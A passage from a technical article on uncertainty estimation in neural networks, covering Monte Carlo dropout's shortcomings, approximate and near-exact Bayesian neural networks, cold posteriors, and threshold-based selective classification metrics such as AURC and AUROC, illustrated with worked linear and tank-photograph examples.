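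Even if the derivation is sound, it shows only that training looks for the best distribution in the family, which may still be a poor match for the posterior. The family is quite restricted. The designer usually fixes $p$, so training can adjust only $M$. Suppose $p = 0.8$ and, as is common, the network divides the outputs of the units it keeps by 0.8 so that the average output doesn't change. A weight $w$ then acts as $w/0.8$ with probability 0.8 and as zero with probability 0.2. Its mean is $w$ and its standard deviation is $|w|/2$, however much or little the data constrain it. In an exact posterior, a large weight can be almost certain, and a weight with a mean of zero can be very uncertain.

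### The linear example with dropout

The earlier linear example shows what this restriction does. The training set now contains many copies of the two observations, an output of 2 for (1, 0, 0) and −1 for (0, 1, 0). Dropout acts on the three inputs with a keep probability of 0.8, and there is slight weight decay. For the first observation, the average squared error over the random choices is

$$(2-w_1)^2 + 0.25\,w_1^2 .$$

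The second term is the variance that dropout adds, and training can reduce it only by shrinking the weight. The minimum is at $w_1 = 2/1.25 = 1.6$. In the same way, the second weight becomes −0.8. No observation involves the third feature, so weight decay brings the third weight to zero. The weights are therefore about (1.6, −0.8, 0), and the variance of the prediction at $x$ is

$$0.25\sum_i (w_i x_i)^2 .$$

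At (3, 2, 0) this is $0.25 \times (4.8^2 + 1.6^2) = 6.4$. The table shows the individual predictions behind that figure.

| Features kept, of the first two | Probability | Prediction for (3, 2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.64 | 4 |
| First only | 0.16 | 6 |
| Second only | 0.16 | −2 |
| Neither | 0.04 | 0 |

The mean prediction is 3.2, although the data determine that the answer is 4. At (0, 0, 1), where the data don't constrain the answer, every prediction is 0, so the variance is 0. The next table compares these variances with the KWIK learner's responses and with the variance across random seeds in an ensemble trained without weight decay.

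| Input | KWIK learner | Variance across seeds | Dropout variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 0) | 4 | 0 | 6.4 |
| (3, 2, 5) | ⊥ | $25\sigma^2$ | 6.4 |
| (0, 0, 1) | ⊥ | $\sigma^2$ | 0 |

Of the first and last inputs, dropout gives the higher variance to the one the learner can answer. A learner that abstained when the variance was above 1 would therefore refuse that input and answer the other, which it hasn't learned to answer. Removing the weight decay would barely help, because the third weight would stay at its random starting value, and a starting value of 0.1 gives a variance of only 0.0025 at (0, 0, 1).

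A real network spreads its computation over many hidden units, so these figures don't apply to it, but its uncertainty still depends on the size of its weights. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, note that with a fixed dropout rate, larger weights produce more epistemic uncertainty. The network can reduce this uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which makes it fit the data worse, and they call this a degeneracy of the model.

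### More data, same variance

Adding more copies of the two observations changes neither the 6.4 nor the 0, because the average loss is the same for a hundred copies as for one, so training arrives at the same weights. With noisy observations, a hundred times as many copies would reduce an exact Bayesian learner's variance at (3, 2, 0) to about a hundredth of its value.

In 2016, Ian Osband objected that the uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout need not shrink as a model sees more data. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which he wrote with two colleagues, states the objection as a lemma: for any network architecture and any loss, duplicating the dataset leaves the distribution of dropout predictions unchanged. The paper calls the lemma somewhat contrived, since real data rarely consist of exact duplicates. But the problem is serious for an agent that uses this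 uncertainty to decide what to explore, because it can't distinguish something it has observed once from something it has observed a thousand times.

One possible defence is that the lemma holds the weight decay fixed, whereas the formula for $\lambda$ requires it to fall in proportion to $1/N$. This makes little difference in the linear example, because the decay is already slight. As it approaches zero, the first two weights approach 1.6 and −0.8, which still give a variance of 6.4.

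Gal, Hron and Kendall offer a better reply, which is to learn the dropout rate from the data. They agree that it should fall to zero as data accumulate without limit. With $r = 1-p$ as the probability of dropping a unit, their objective includes a term that the derivation for a fixed rate can ignore:

$$-\frac{K}{N}\big[-r\log r-(1-r)\log(1-r)\big],$$

where $K$ is the number of units to which dropout applies. The expression in brackets is the entropy of the on/off choice, which is highest at $r = 0.5$. This term pushes the rate towards one half, especially in large networks, but dividing by $N$ weakens it as the dataset grows. The loss on the data then dominates and pushes the rate down.

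Gradient descent can't adjust a probability through a choice between 0 and 1, so the method replaces that choice with a smooth approximation called the concrete distribution. It draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$\tilde z = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\log\frac{r}{1-r}+\log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right),$$

where the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a $\tilde z$ near 1 means that the unit is off. With $r = 0.2$ and $t = 0.1$, a draw of $u = 0.9$ gives 0.9997 and a draw of 0.5 gives about one in a million. Almost every draw is close to 0 or 1, but the result changes smoothly with $r$.

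Gal and colleagues tested the method on data from a straight line with noise of standard deviation 1. As the dataset grew from 10 points to 10,000, the learned dropout rates fell from nearly 0.5 in every layer to between 0.2 and 0.4. The epistemic estimate also fell, and the aleatoric estimate approached the true value of 1. *BFBrain* (2023), a physics package that keeps adding to its own training data, adopted the method because, according to its documentation, a fixed rate would make comparisons of uncertainty between rounds of training meaningless.

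In the linear example, a learned dropout rate answers Osband's objection but leaves another problem. The variance at (3, 2, 0) is $40\,r(1-r)$, which falls from 6.4 at $r = 0.2$ to 0.4 at $r = 0.01$. At (0, 0, 1) it is zero for every value of $r$, because dropping a weight of zero has no effect. The learner should become more certain about what it has observed, but it is also certain about what it has not observed, even before the rate falls. Gal and Ghahramani suggest an extension that could help, in which the two narrow normal distributions no longer shrink to nothing. If each weight had its own adjustable width, the third weight could stay as uncertain as it is under the prior. *Randomized Prior Functions* acknowledges that a learned rate improves the approximation in the long run, but says there is no guarantee of how quickly it improves or how close it gets to exact inference.

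### Far from the data and between the data

Gal and Ghahramani tested the method on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa. They trained networks on the earlier part of the record and had them predict values well beyond it. With dropout off, the network confidently predicted an absurd value. With dropout on, the average prediction was still wrong, but in networks with ReLU units the predictions varied widely. With tanh units, whose outputs level off between −1 and 1, the variation stayed bounded.

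The ReLU result may reflect only the size of the inputs rather than the lack of training data near them. In the linear example, the dropout variance is 100 times as large at (30, 20, 0) as at (3, 2, 0), even though the data determine the answer equally well at both points. Gal and Ghahramani warn in their appendix that uncertainty can increase with the magnitude of the data. A gap in the middle of the training data is a more informative test, because inputs there are unfamiliar but not unusually large.

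Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) ran this test in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*. They fitted models to a one-dimensional function, a sine wave added to a random quadratic curve, using 15, 50 or 150 noisy training points with none between −0.5 and 0.5. They compared dropout with a Gaussian process and with a Bayesian neural network whose weights came from the No-U-Turn Sampler, an algorithm that draws samples from the posterior. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 15%.

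The Gaussian process and the sampled Bayesian network were more uncertain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout variance was nearly constant across the range, and sometimes lower in regions without data than in regions with data. Djupskås and colleagues found this with all four random seeds they compared. More noise in the training data raised the dropout variance, but by about the same amount everywhere.

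The two-dimensional task used a surface with ripples in the centre, and all the training points came from outside a circle around them. The Gaussian process was uncertain inside the circle. The dropout network, with 124 units per layer and 10,000 training points, made large errors there, but its variance was the same as elsewhere. It needed 20 times as many points as the Gaussian process to fit the region outside the circle equally well, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the result.

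Combining dropout networks trained from different seeds gave a more reasonable pattern, with more uncertainty in the gap and beyond the data. The improvement was greater when the networks were trained without dropout. The useful disagreement therefore came mainly from the seeds, which fits Fort and colleagues' finding that switching off units in a trained network changes its predictions much less than retraining does. But training several networks removes the main advantage of Monte Carlo dropout, which is that it needs only one.

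These were small networks on artificial problems, and Djupskås and colleagues say that further experiments are needed before the method can be fully rejected. They also don't make clear whether the main runs used dropout during training, as the Bayesian argument requires. In one comparison, the sampled network used tanh units while the dropout network used ReLU, so the two differed in more than the method of inference. Still, the failure in the gap is unlikely to be due only to these settings, since theorems about uncertainty between clusters of data predict something similar for some simple networks.

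### The practical case

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network, and an engineer can apply it to an existing dropout network without retraining. The extra computation comes from the repeated predictions, which can run in parallel. Averaging these predictions can also improve accuracy slightly. *what my deep model doesnt know* (2015), a conference poster on the method, reports that averaging reduced the error rates of three existing CIFAR-10 networks by 0.05 to 0.24 percentage points.

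The method can also help rank classifications by how likely they are to be wrong, even if it can't detect gaps in the data. Suppose dropout moves the raw score of every input up or down by about 1. With two classes, a score of 4 gives probabilities between 0.95 and 0.99, while a score of 0 gives probabilities between 0.27 and 0.73. The runs therefore disagree most near the boundary between the classes, where many mistakes occur. Softmax confidence would give much the same ranking in this case, so evaluations need to compare the method with a single ordinary prediction to find out whether the repeated runs add anything.

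Medical imaging suits such a ranking because a doctor can review the doubtful cases. Live Free or Dichotomize's *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (2017), a summary of a paper on diagnosis, reports that dropout uncertainty worked well for this purpose, and benchmarks on retinal photographs have since tested it in more detail. A hospital would have to choose a separate threshold for each model. Gal and Ghahramani point out that a standard deviation of 5 is high if most inputs have standard deviations between 0.2 and 2, but low if most have standard deviations between 10 and 15. They suggest comparing each new value with those on the training set.

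The results also depend on how carefully the designer tunes the network. In *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification*, Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2025) describe performance as heavily dependent on the dropout rate, although tanh networks with rates of 0.1 and 0.2 ended up with almost the same uncertainty in the carbon dioxide experiment. Asgharnezhad and colleagues used search algorithms to choose settings such as the rate and the number of units, and added a penalty on entropy to the training loss. They measured, among other things, the share of predictions that were either right and certain or wrong and uncertain. On the noisiest version of an artificial two-class problem, this share was 73.5% for standard Monte Carlo dropout. The entropy penalty alone raised it to 77%, and the best search raised it to 85.5% without changing the accuracy of 92.5%.

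An equally accurate system that treated all its predictions as certain would have scored 92.5%, so even the tuned version flagged more correct answers than mistakes. But the measure weights a needless referral the same as a missed error, and in medical diagnosis a missed error is usually much worse.

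## Bayesian neural networks, approximate and near-exact

Many of the faults of Monte Carlo dropout come from the narrow family of weight distributions that dropout can produce. A natural response is to approximate the Bayesian posterior more closely. If $w$ stands for all the weights of a network and $D$ for the training data, the posterior is

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{\int p(D \mid w')\,p(w')\,dw'},$$

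where $p(w)$ is the prior and $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the training labels. The prediction for a new input $x$ is an average over the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p(y \mid x, w_m).$$

Each draw $w_m$ from the posterior acts as an ensemble member, so the usual measures of disagreement apply.

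The numerator of the first formula is easy to compute for any setting of the weights by running the network on the training set, but the denominator adds up the same quantity over every possible setting. A grid with ten values for each of only 100 weights would have $10^{100}$ points, and modern networks have millions of weights. The integrals also have no closed form, because a network's output is a complicated nonlinear function of its weights. As *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) explains, the usual approximations replace the integrals with optimisation or sampling.

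### What each approximation gives up

Mean-field variational inference is the standard optimisation-based method. It minimises the same objective used in the derivation of dropout, but gives each weight its own independent normal distribution. Learning a mean and a variance for each weight doubles the number of parameters to train. The method also ignores correlations between weights, which can matter a great deal.

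Suppose a linear rule has true weights of 2 and −1 for its first two features, and the learner's prior gives every weight a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The learner observes an output of 1 for the input (1, 1, 0), with noise of standard deviation 0.1. This tightly constrains the sum of the first two weights but not their difference, so the two weights are strongly negatively correlated in the exact posterior. The best mean-field approximation has the right means but gives each of these weights a variance of 1/101.

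| Input | True output | Mean prediction | Exact standard deviation | Mean-field standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| (1, −1, 0) | 3 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| (0, 0, 1) | $w_3$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A KWIK learner would abstain on the last two inputs. The mean-field learner is uncertain about the third, where the missing information is about a single weight, but it is as confident about (1, −1, 0) as about the input it has observed. Its prediction for (1, −1, 0) is off by 21 of its own standard deviations.

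The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network. It fits a normal distribution around the trained weights $w^*$, with covariance $H^{-1}$, where $H$ measures how sharply the log posterior curves downwards at $w^*$ in each direction. This keeps the correlations between weights, and it is exact in the linear example. But it covers only one of the many solutions that fit the data, and it assumes that the posterior is normal around that solution. For a network with a million weights, $H$ has $10^{12}$ entries, so engineers simplify it.

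A simpler approach is to apply the Bayesian treatment to the last layer only. The earlier layers turn an input into features $\varphi(x)$, and the last layer is a linear model of those features. If its weights have a covariance $\Sigma$, the variance of the output is $\varphi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \varphi(x)$, which can be computed in one pass through the network. Gillis and Trappenberg credit a last-layer method from 2020 with correcting the overconfidence of ReLU networks far from the data. The drawback is that this approach treats the features as certain. If a tank detector's features recorded only brightness, a tank in sunshine would have the same features as sunlit trees, and the last layer would be no more uncertain about the tank than about the trees.

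Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples from the posterior instead of fitting a distribution to it. It treats the current weights as the position of a particle on a landscape that is lowest where the posterior density is highest.

1. Give the particle a random push.
2. Simulate its motion in many small steps, computing the slope of the landscape on the whole training set at each step.
3. Accept the end point as the next sample with a probability that corrects for errors in the simulation. Otherwise, keep the old position.
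4. Repeat, and discard the early samples.

The third step uses only the ratio of two posterior values, so the denominator, which is impossible to compute, cancels. The samples approach the true posterior if the simulation runs for long enough, but HMC is slow. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is a related method that needs less computation. It adds noise to ordinary training steps on small batches of data, but it leaves out the correction, so its samples are biased.

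### Uncertainty between two clusters of data

Theoretical work also addresses the failure of small dropout networks in a gap in the training data. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two requirements for a good approximation: the family of distributions must contain one close to the posterior, and training must find it.

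For regression with one hidden layer of ReLU units, they proved that the first requirement can fail. Let $r$ lie on the line segment between two inputs $p$ and $q$. Suppose either that the segment passes through the origin and $r$ is closer to the origin than both ends, or that the segment crosses a plane $x_d = 0$ at a right angle and $r$ is closer to that plane than both ends. Then any mean-field normal distribution over the weights satisfies

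$$\mathrm{Var}\,f(r) \leq \mathrm{Var}\,f(p) + \mathrm{Var}\,f(q).$$

If the standard deviation is 0.1 at two clusters of data on either side of the origin, it can be at most 0.14 at the points between them that the theorem covers, however wide the gap. For dropout that is not applied to the inputs, Foong and colleagues proved that the variance is a convex function of the input, so between two points it cannot exceed the larger of its values at those points. Neither result depends on the prior or the training procedure.

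The reason is easiest to see with the first layer fixed. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' values $\psi(a_i(x))$ plus a constant $b$, and the output weights $w_i$ are independent, so

$$\mathrm{Var}\,f(x) = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(w_i)\,\psi(a_i(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}(b).$$

Each squared ReLU value is flat on one side and curves upwards on the other. A sum of such curves can't be low at both ends and high in the middle. Correlated weights would add terms that can be negative, which could keep the variance low at the data and let it rise in between. The exact posterior's variance does rise in between. On a problem with two clusters of points, HMC and a Gaussian process that represents an infinitely wide network gave much higher uncertainty between the clusters than at the data, while the uncertainty from mean-field inference and dropout was no higher there than at the data.

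In principle, a second hidden layer removes the restriction. Foong and colleagues proved that both families can approximate any continuous mean and any continuous non-negative variance with two hidden layers. Their construction for the mean-field case uses two units in the second hidden layer. One represents the desired mean. The other has the value $\sqrt{h(x)}$, where $h(x)$ is the desired variance, and its output weight has mean 0 and variance 1, so the network's output has variance $h(x)$.

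The evidence on whether training finds such a solution is experimental. Between the clusters, the standard deviations from mean-field inference and dropout were often about a tenth of the Gaussian process's, and adding layers didn't help. When Foong and colleagues started training from weights that already gave the right variance, training removed the extra uncertainty between the clusters, so the objective is at least partly responsible.

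They also tested the effect on active learning, where a model chooses which points to have labelled, using 11,934 measurements of naval propulsion with 14 features. Each model started with five labelled points and chose 50 more, always where it was least certain. The Gaussian process corresponding to one hidden layer reached an error of 0.04, against 0.12 with randomly chosen points. The mean-field network with one hidden layer reached 0.94, against 0.15 with random points, because it chose no points from whole clusters near the middle of the data. Always predicting the average would have given an error of about 1. With four hidden layers, the mean-field network did about as well as with random points, with an error of 0.31 against 0.32.

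*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) gives a more optimistic view of depth. It emphasizes that the result for one hidden layer depends on many conditions, and it shows a mean-field network with three hidden layers of 100 units that becomes less certain between two groups of points. The example proves that training can find such a solution, but not that it usually will. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that mean-field inference performed far worse in such gaps than a much older method, a Laplace approximation that treats the network as linear in its weights near the trained solution. It also notes that the standard splits of common regression datasets do not adequately test for this problem.

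### A near-exact posterior for image networks

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a better approximation is all that a Bayesian network needs, as these results might suggest. The researchers ran HMC on networks of practical design, regardless of how much computation it required, using 512 of Google's TPU chips. On CIFAR-10, each sample took 70,248 simulation steps and roughly an hour, and they kept 720 samples from three separate runs. This took the equivalent of over 60 million passes through the training data, about 2,400 times as many as their deep ensemble of 50 networks needed.

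Nobody can prove that such a run has reached the true posterior. The three runs had clearly not explored the same range of weights, but their predictions were similar. On CIFAR-10, about 91% of the predicted probabilities differed little between runs, according to a standard convergence test. The next table compares HMC with methods that need less compute, on the ordinary test images and on copies with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. Results on the corrupted copies are averaged over five intensities. "Agreement" is the share of images on which a method chose the same class as HMC. For HMC itself, it compares one run with the other two.

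| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, CIFAR-10 | Agreement, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% | 86.0% |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% | 72.0% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% | 79.3% |
| Mean-field inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% | 78.0% |

On familiar images, HMC was the most accurate method. The deep ensemble, which many researchers consider non-Bayesian, predicted the same class as HMC more often than mean-field inference did. But on corrupted images HMC was the least accurate of the five, and when the corruption was severe, even a single ordinary network was more accurate. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that doing well on corrupted images may be a sign that an approximate Bayesian method approximates the posterior poorly.

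All the networks were trained without data augmentation, the usual practice of adding altered copies of the training images, because augmentation has no clean Bayesian interpretation. Their accuracies are therefore lower than usual for such networks.

### Weights that the training data leave free

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues explained this in a second 2021 paper, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. They began with the handwritten digits of MNIST, whose corner pixels are black in every image. A black pixel has the value zero, so the first-layer weights attached to it don't affect any training prediction. If the prior treats these weights as independent of the others, the data don't change their distribution, and every posterior sample draws their values at random from the prior. Noise in a test image can make the corner pixels non-zero, and the network then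 multiplies them by these random weights and passes the result to the next layer.

An ordinary network trained with weight decay has weights near zero in the same places, so the corners have little effect on its output. The same is true of each member of a deep ensemble, so averaging them is safer here.

In a linear model, the random weights would widen the spread of the predictions without moving their average, because positive and negative values cancel. A ReLU unit sets negative values to zero and keeps positive ones, so the random weights also raise its average. Suppose the familiar pixels contribute 1 to a unit, and a corner pixel has a weight drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. When the pixel is black, the unit's value is 1. When the pixel's value is 5, the unit's average value over the posterior rises to about 2.5. With a weight of zero, the unit's value would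 still be 1.

The same happens along any direction in which the training inputs don't vary. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal, for example, the data never constrain the difference between their weights. Izmailov and colleagues proved that, given independent normal priors, the posterior equals the prior along all such directions in the first layer. Convolutional networks apply the same small filter across the whole image, so the relevant directions are those in which small patches never vary. Mean-field inference can lose the posterior variance along these directions, as it did at (1, −1, 0) in the linear example, which may be one reason it coped better with corruption.

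The experiments fit the theory. When Izmailov and colleagues added noise along the 50 directions in which the MNIST images vary most, HMC and an ordinary network were about equally robust. Noise along the 50 directions of least variation hurt HMC much more than the ordinary network. In a larger network on CIFAR-10, the most severe pixelation reduced HMC's accuracy to 44%, compared with 69% for the ordinary network. A very small training set has a similar effect because it leaves more directions unconstrained. With 50 training digits, HMC's test accuracy was 53.4% and the ordinary network's was 66.4%, but with 1,000 digits both reached about 90%.

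### A worse average and a possible signal

Random weights on unseen directions harm a learner that must answer, but they could be what a learner that can abstain needs. In the linear example, the third weight keeps its prior variance until the learner observes an input that involves the third feature, so the prediction's variance is high at (0, 0, 1), where a KWIK learner abstains. Weight decay makes the members of an ensemble agree on such inputs, which improves their average prediction on corrupted images but removes the disagreement that would signal an unfamiliar input.

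Izmailov and colleagues objected to using HMC's uncertainty only to detect unfamiliar inputs, because a good representation of uncertainty should not signal near-total ignorance about an image that is slightly corrupted but still easy to recognise. Abstaining on all such images would needlessly lower coverage, since an ordinary network classifies many of them correctly. HMC's confidence also did not fully reflect its loss of accuracy. When corruption was severe, its calibration was much worse than a deep ensemble's, and for pixelation and one kind of noise it was worse than a single network's.

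Abstention needs only a score that ranks doubtful inputs correctly, so calibration doesn't settle whether a model can abstain well. In the first paper, Izmailov and colleagues measured how well the confidence of the averaged prediction separated CIFAR-10 test images from images in other datasets. For photographs of house numbers, the probability of correctly ranking a random pair of images, one from each dataset, was 0.881 for HMC and 0.853 for the deep ensemble. For CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, it was 0.857 and 0.853. A specialised detector scored 0.991 and 0.882 on the two tests. The near-exact posterior therefore separated the images slightly better than the ensemble did. The images from the other datasets had no correct label among the known classes, so these results don't show how well HMC would rank corrupted images that do have one.

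The second paper also proposed a remedy, which is to give the first-layer weights a prior covariance of $\alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training inputs and $\epsilon$ is small. This makes the prior variance tiny in directions along which the inputs don't vary. With this prior, HMC's accuracy was competitive with deep ensembles on corrupted images, although it was still less accurate than an ordinary network on some corruptions. In the linear example, the same prior would keep $w_3$ near zero, and the learner would confidently answer 4 on (3, 2, 5). That answer is right only if the third feature is irrelevant, like a meaningless corner pixel. The training data don't show whether it is, so the choice of prior has to be based on knowledge of the problem.

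### Cold posteriors

In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues reported that Bayesian neural networks did better with a deliberately distorted posterior,

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big(p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T},$$

where $T$ is a temperature. At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary posterior, and below 1 it is "cold", or more concentrated. They found that the ordinary posterior was worse than a single conventionally trained network and that cooling it helped considerably. If the model and prior were right and the computation accurate, this would be surprising. They suspected the usual normal priors.

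Izmailov and colleagues traced most of the effect to data augmentation. Using Wenzel and colleagues' own code on CIFAR-10, they found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raised accuracy from 87.5% to 91.1% with augmentation but reduced it from 86.9% to 85.2% without. A plausible reason is that altered copies of an image carry extra information, so the posterior ought to be narrower than one that counts each image once. The sampler, a relative of SGLD, may also contribute, because its bias tends to spread the samples too widely and cooling would partly correct this. In HMC runs on film reviews without augmentation, $T = 1$ gave the highest accuracy of the temperatures tested.

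Cooling can make abstention less reliable in a way that accuracy on familiar data doesn't reveal. With a normal posterior, a temperature of 0.1 divides every variance by ten, as if the learner had ten times the data and a prior ten times as precise. This includes the variance at (0, 0, 1), about which the learner has no data.

### Arbitrary priors and wrong models

A prior over weights rarely expresses anyone's beliefs, and its effect on the network's outputs can be hard to foresee. Foong and colleagues describe a network with four hidden layers of 50 units each and a prior variance of 1 on every weight. Before training, its output at the origin has a standard deviation of about 1,000, which is far too large for data scaled to have a standard deviation of 1.

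Izmailov and colleagues found that accuracy was not very sensitive to the prior. A wide range of prior variances worked well on both images and film reviews, and three differently shaped priors gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9% on the reviews. They took this to mean that the network's design matters more than the prior on its weights. But accuracy on familiar data only tests the directions that the data constrain. In the other directions, the prior alone determines the disagreement. In the linear example, raising the prior standard deviation of the third weight from 0.1 to 10, with the other priors unchanged, multiplies the variance at (0, 0, 1) by 10,000 without changing the fit to the training data. A threshold chosen under one prior could therefore be useless under another.

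A misspecified model causes the opposite problem, a posterior that narrows around a wrong answer. The earlier rule with an interaction between the first two features gave 7 for the input (3, 2, 0), while every linear rule that fitted the data gave 4. Suppose the learner has 100 observations each of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with noise of standard deviation 1. Its posterior at (3, 2, 0) has a standard deviation of about 0.36, so the true answer is more than eight standard deviations away. With 10,000 observations of each, the true answer is more than 80 standard deviations away. More accurate inference would not help, because this posterior is already exact.

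### Cheaper posteriors

HMC is far too slow for practical use, and recent work has looked for posteriors that are cheaper but still include correlations. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, write each $m \times n$ matrix of weights as a product of two thin matrices,

$$W = AB^\top,$$

where $A$ has $m$ rows, $B$ has $n$ rows, and both have only $r$ columns. They then apply mean-field inference to the entries of $A$ and $B$. For a 512 × 512 layer with $r = 16$, this takes 32,768 means and variances, compared with 524,288 for mean-field inference on $W$ itself.

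The entries of $A$ and $B$ are independent, but the weights are not. Two weights in the same row of $W$ share entries of $A$, so they tend to vary together. The method is "singular" because all its probability lies on matrices of rank $r$ or less, which fill no volume in the space of all matrices. This excludes most settings of the weights. If $W^*$ is the best unrestricted matrix for a single layer, replacing it with its closest rank-$r$ approximation changes the expected loss by at most

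$$LR\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i>r}\sigma_i^2},$$

where $R$ is the largest size of an input, $L$ is how fast the loss can change with the output, and the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W^*$, which measure how strongly it acts in successive directions. The restriction is therefore harmless if those values fall quickly. The bound concerns the loss, and gives no assurance that the variance will be high where data are missing.

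Toure and Stephens report competitive predictions with up to 33 times fewer parameters than a deep ensemble of five networks. If the ensemble's members are full-sized, that is six to seven times fewer than a single ordinary network. They also found substantially better detection of unfamiliar inputs, and often better calibration, than with standard mean-field inference. Deep ensembles could still be better at assigning high probability to the correct answers on familiar data. According to McGill University's press release, *McGill researchers develop a more efficient way to identify when AI responses* (2026), the work is a step towards making uncertainty estimates practical for large systems, but the 33-fold saving came from one experiment.

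Low-rank adapters apply a related idea to pretrained language models. The original weights stay fixed, and fine-tuning learns only a low-rank correction to them. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the correction has 65,536 entries, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. Bayesian versions, several of which appeared in 2024, put a distribution over the correction, which makes approximate inference practical for models that would otherwise be much too large. Toure and Stephens object that this approach does not learn uncertainty from the start, because the pretrained weights remain a single fixed choice. Samples from such a posterior can disagree about what the fine-tuning data did not settle, but they all inherit the original model's errors.

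## Abstaining by threshold on data like the training data

Ensembles, dropout and Bayesian networks all supply several predictions for each input, but the learner still has to turn those predictions into a decision to answer or abstain. It normally does this with a threshold:

1. Compute an uncertainty score $u(x)$ for each input, such as the mutual information or one minus the softmax confidence.
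2. Take labelled data held out from training and find the largest threshold $\tau$ at which the inputs scoring $\tau$ or less have an acceptable error rate.
3. In use, answer if $u(x) \leq \tau$ and give ⊥ otherwise.

A threshold chosen on held-out data should also work on new inputs that resemble that data. In *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026) chose thresholds for three models that classify skin images, aiming for an error rate of 10%. On 1,002 test images, the models' error rates when they answered were 10.1%, 8.7% and 8.6%. To guarantee a limit on the error rate, the threshold must be chosen more cautiously, and a shift in the data can invalidate it altogether.

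### Ten photographs

Suppose a network decides whether each of ten photographs contains a tank and gets seven right. The table lists the photographs from the one the network is most confident about to the one it is least confident about. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk if the network answers only for that photograph and those above it.

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
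|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.98 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.96 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.95 | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 0.93 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.90 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.85 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 0.80 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 0.70 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 0.60 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

A learner that answers only when its confidence is above 0.88 answers for six photographs and gets one wrong. Abstaining more often does not always lower the risk. Reducing coverage from 70% to 40% raises the risk from 14% to 25%, because the learner withholds three correct answers but still gives the wrong one, which has a confidence of 0.95.

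Plotting the last two columns against each other gives the risk–coverage curve. The area under it, called AURC, summarises the curve in one number, and lower is better. With ten inputs, it is the average of the ten risks:

$$\mathrm{AURC} = \int_0^1 R(\phi)\,d\phi \approx \frac{0+0+0+0.25+\dots+0.30}{10} = 0.153.$$

A random order would give 0.30 on average, and a perfect order, with all three mistakes at the bottom, would give 0.065. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) calls the distance from the perfect order the selective classification gap. At 80% coverage the gap here is 12.5 percentage points, because two of the eight answers are mistakes and a perfect order would leave only one. Rabanser splits the gap into five sources of error, including label noise, the model's limits and ranking mistakes.

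AURC depends on a model's accuracy as well as on how well it ranks its answers. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, illustrate this with two models that predict share prices. One is right 95% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.95. The other is right 40% of the time, with a confidence of 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. An investor could use the less accurate model to avoid every mistake, yet its AURC is worse, at about 0.23 compared with 0.05 for the other.

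AUROC measures only the ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The less accurate share-price model scores 1 and the more accurate one scores 0.5. In the table, the right answer has the higher confidence in 16 of the 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, which gives an AUROC of 0.76.

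Galil and colleagues found a similar conflict among the 523 ImageNet classifiers they tested. EfficientNet-V2-XL had higher accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, but it could not exceed 95% accuracy at any coverage. ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%. Of the two, a user who needs 95% accuracy could therefore use only ViT-B/32-SAM, despite its worse AURC.

### Calibration and the order of abstention

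The network in the table is overconfident, since its average confidence is 87% but it is right only 70% of the time. Temperature scaling, a common remedy, divides the raw scores by a number $T$ before the softmax. With $T = 2.7$, the confidences run from 0.85 down to 0.54 and average 70%. Average confidence then also roughly matches accuracy within each half of the table.

| Photographs | Accuracy | Average confidence before | Average confidence after |
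|---|---|---|---|
| Five most confident | 80% | 96% | 78% |
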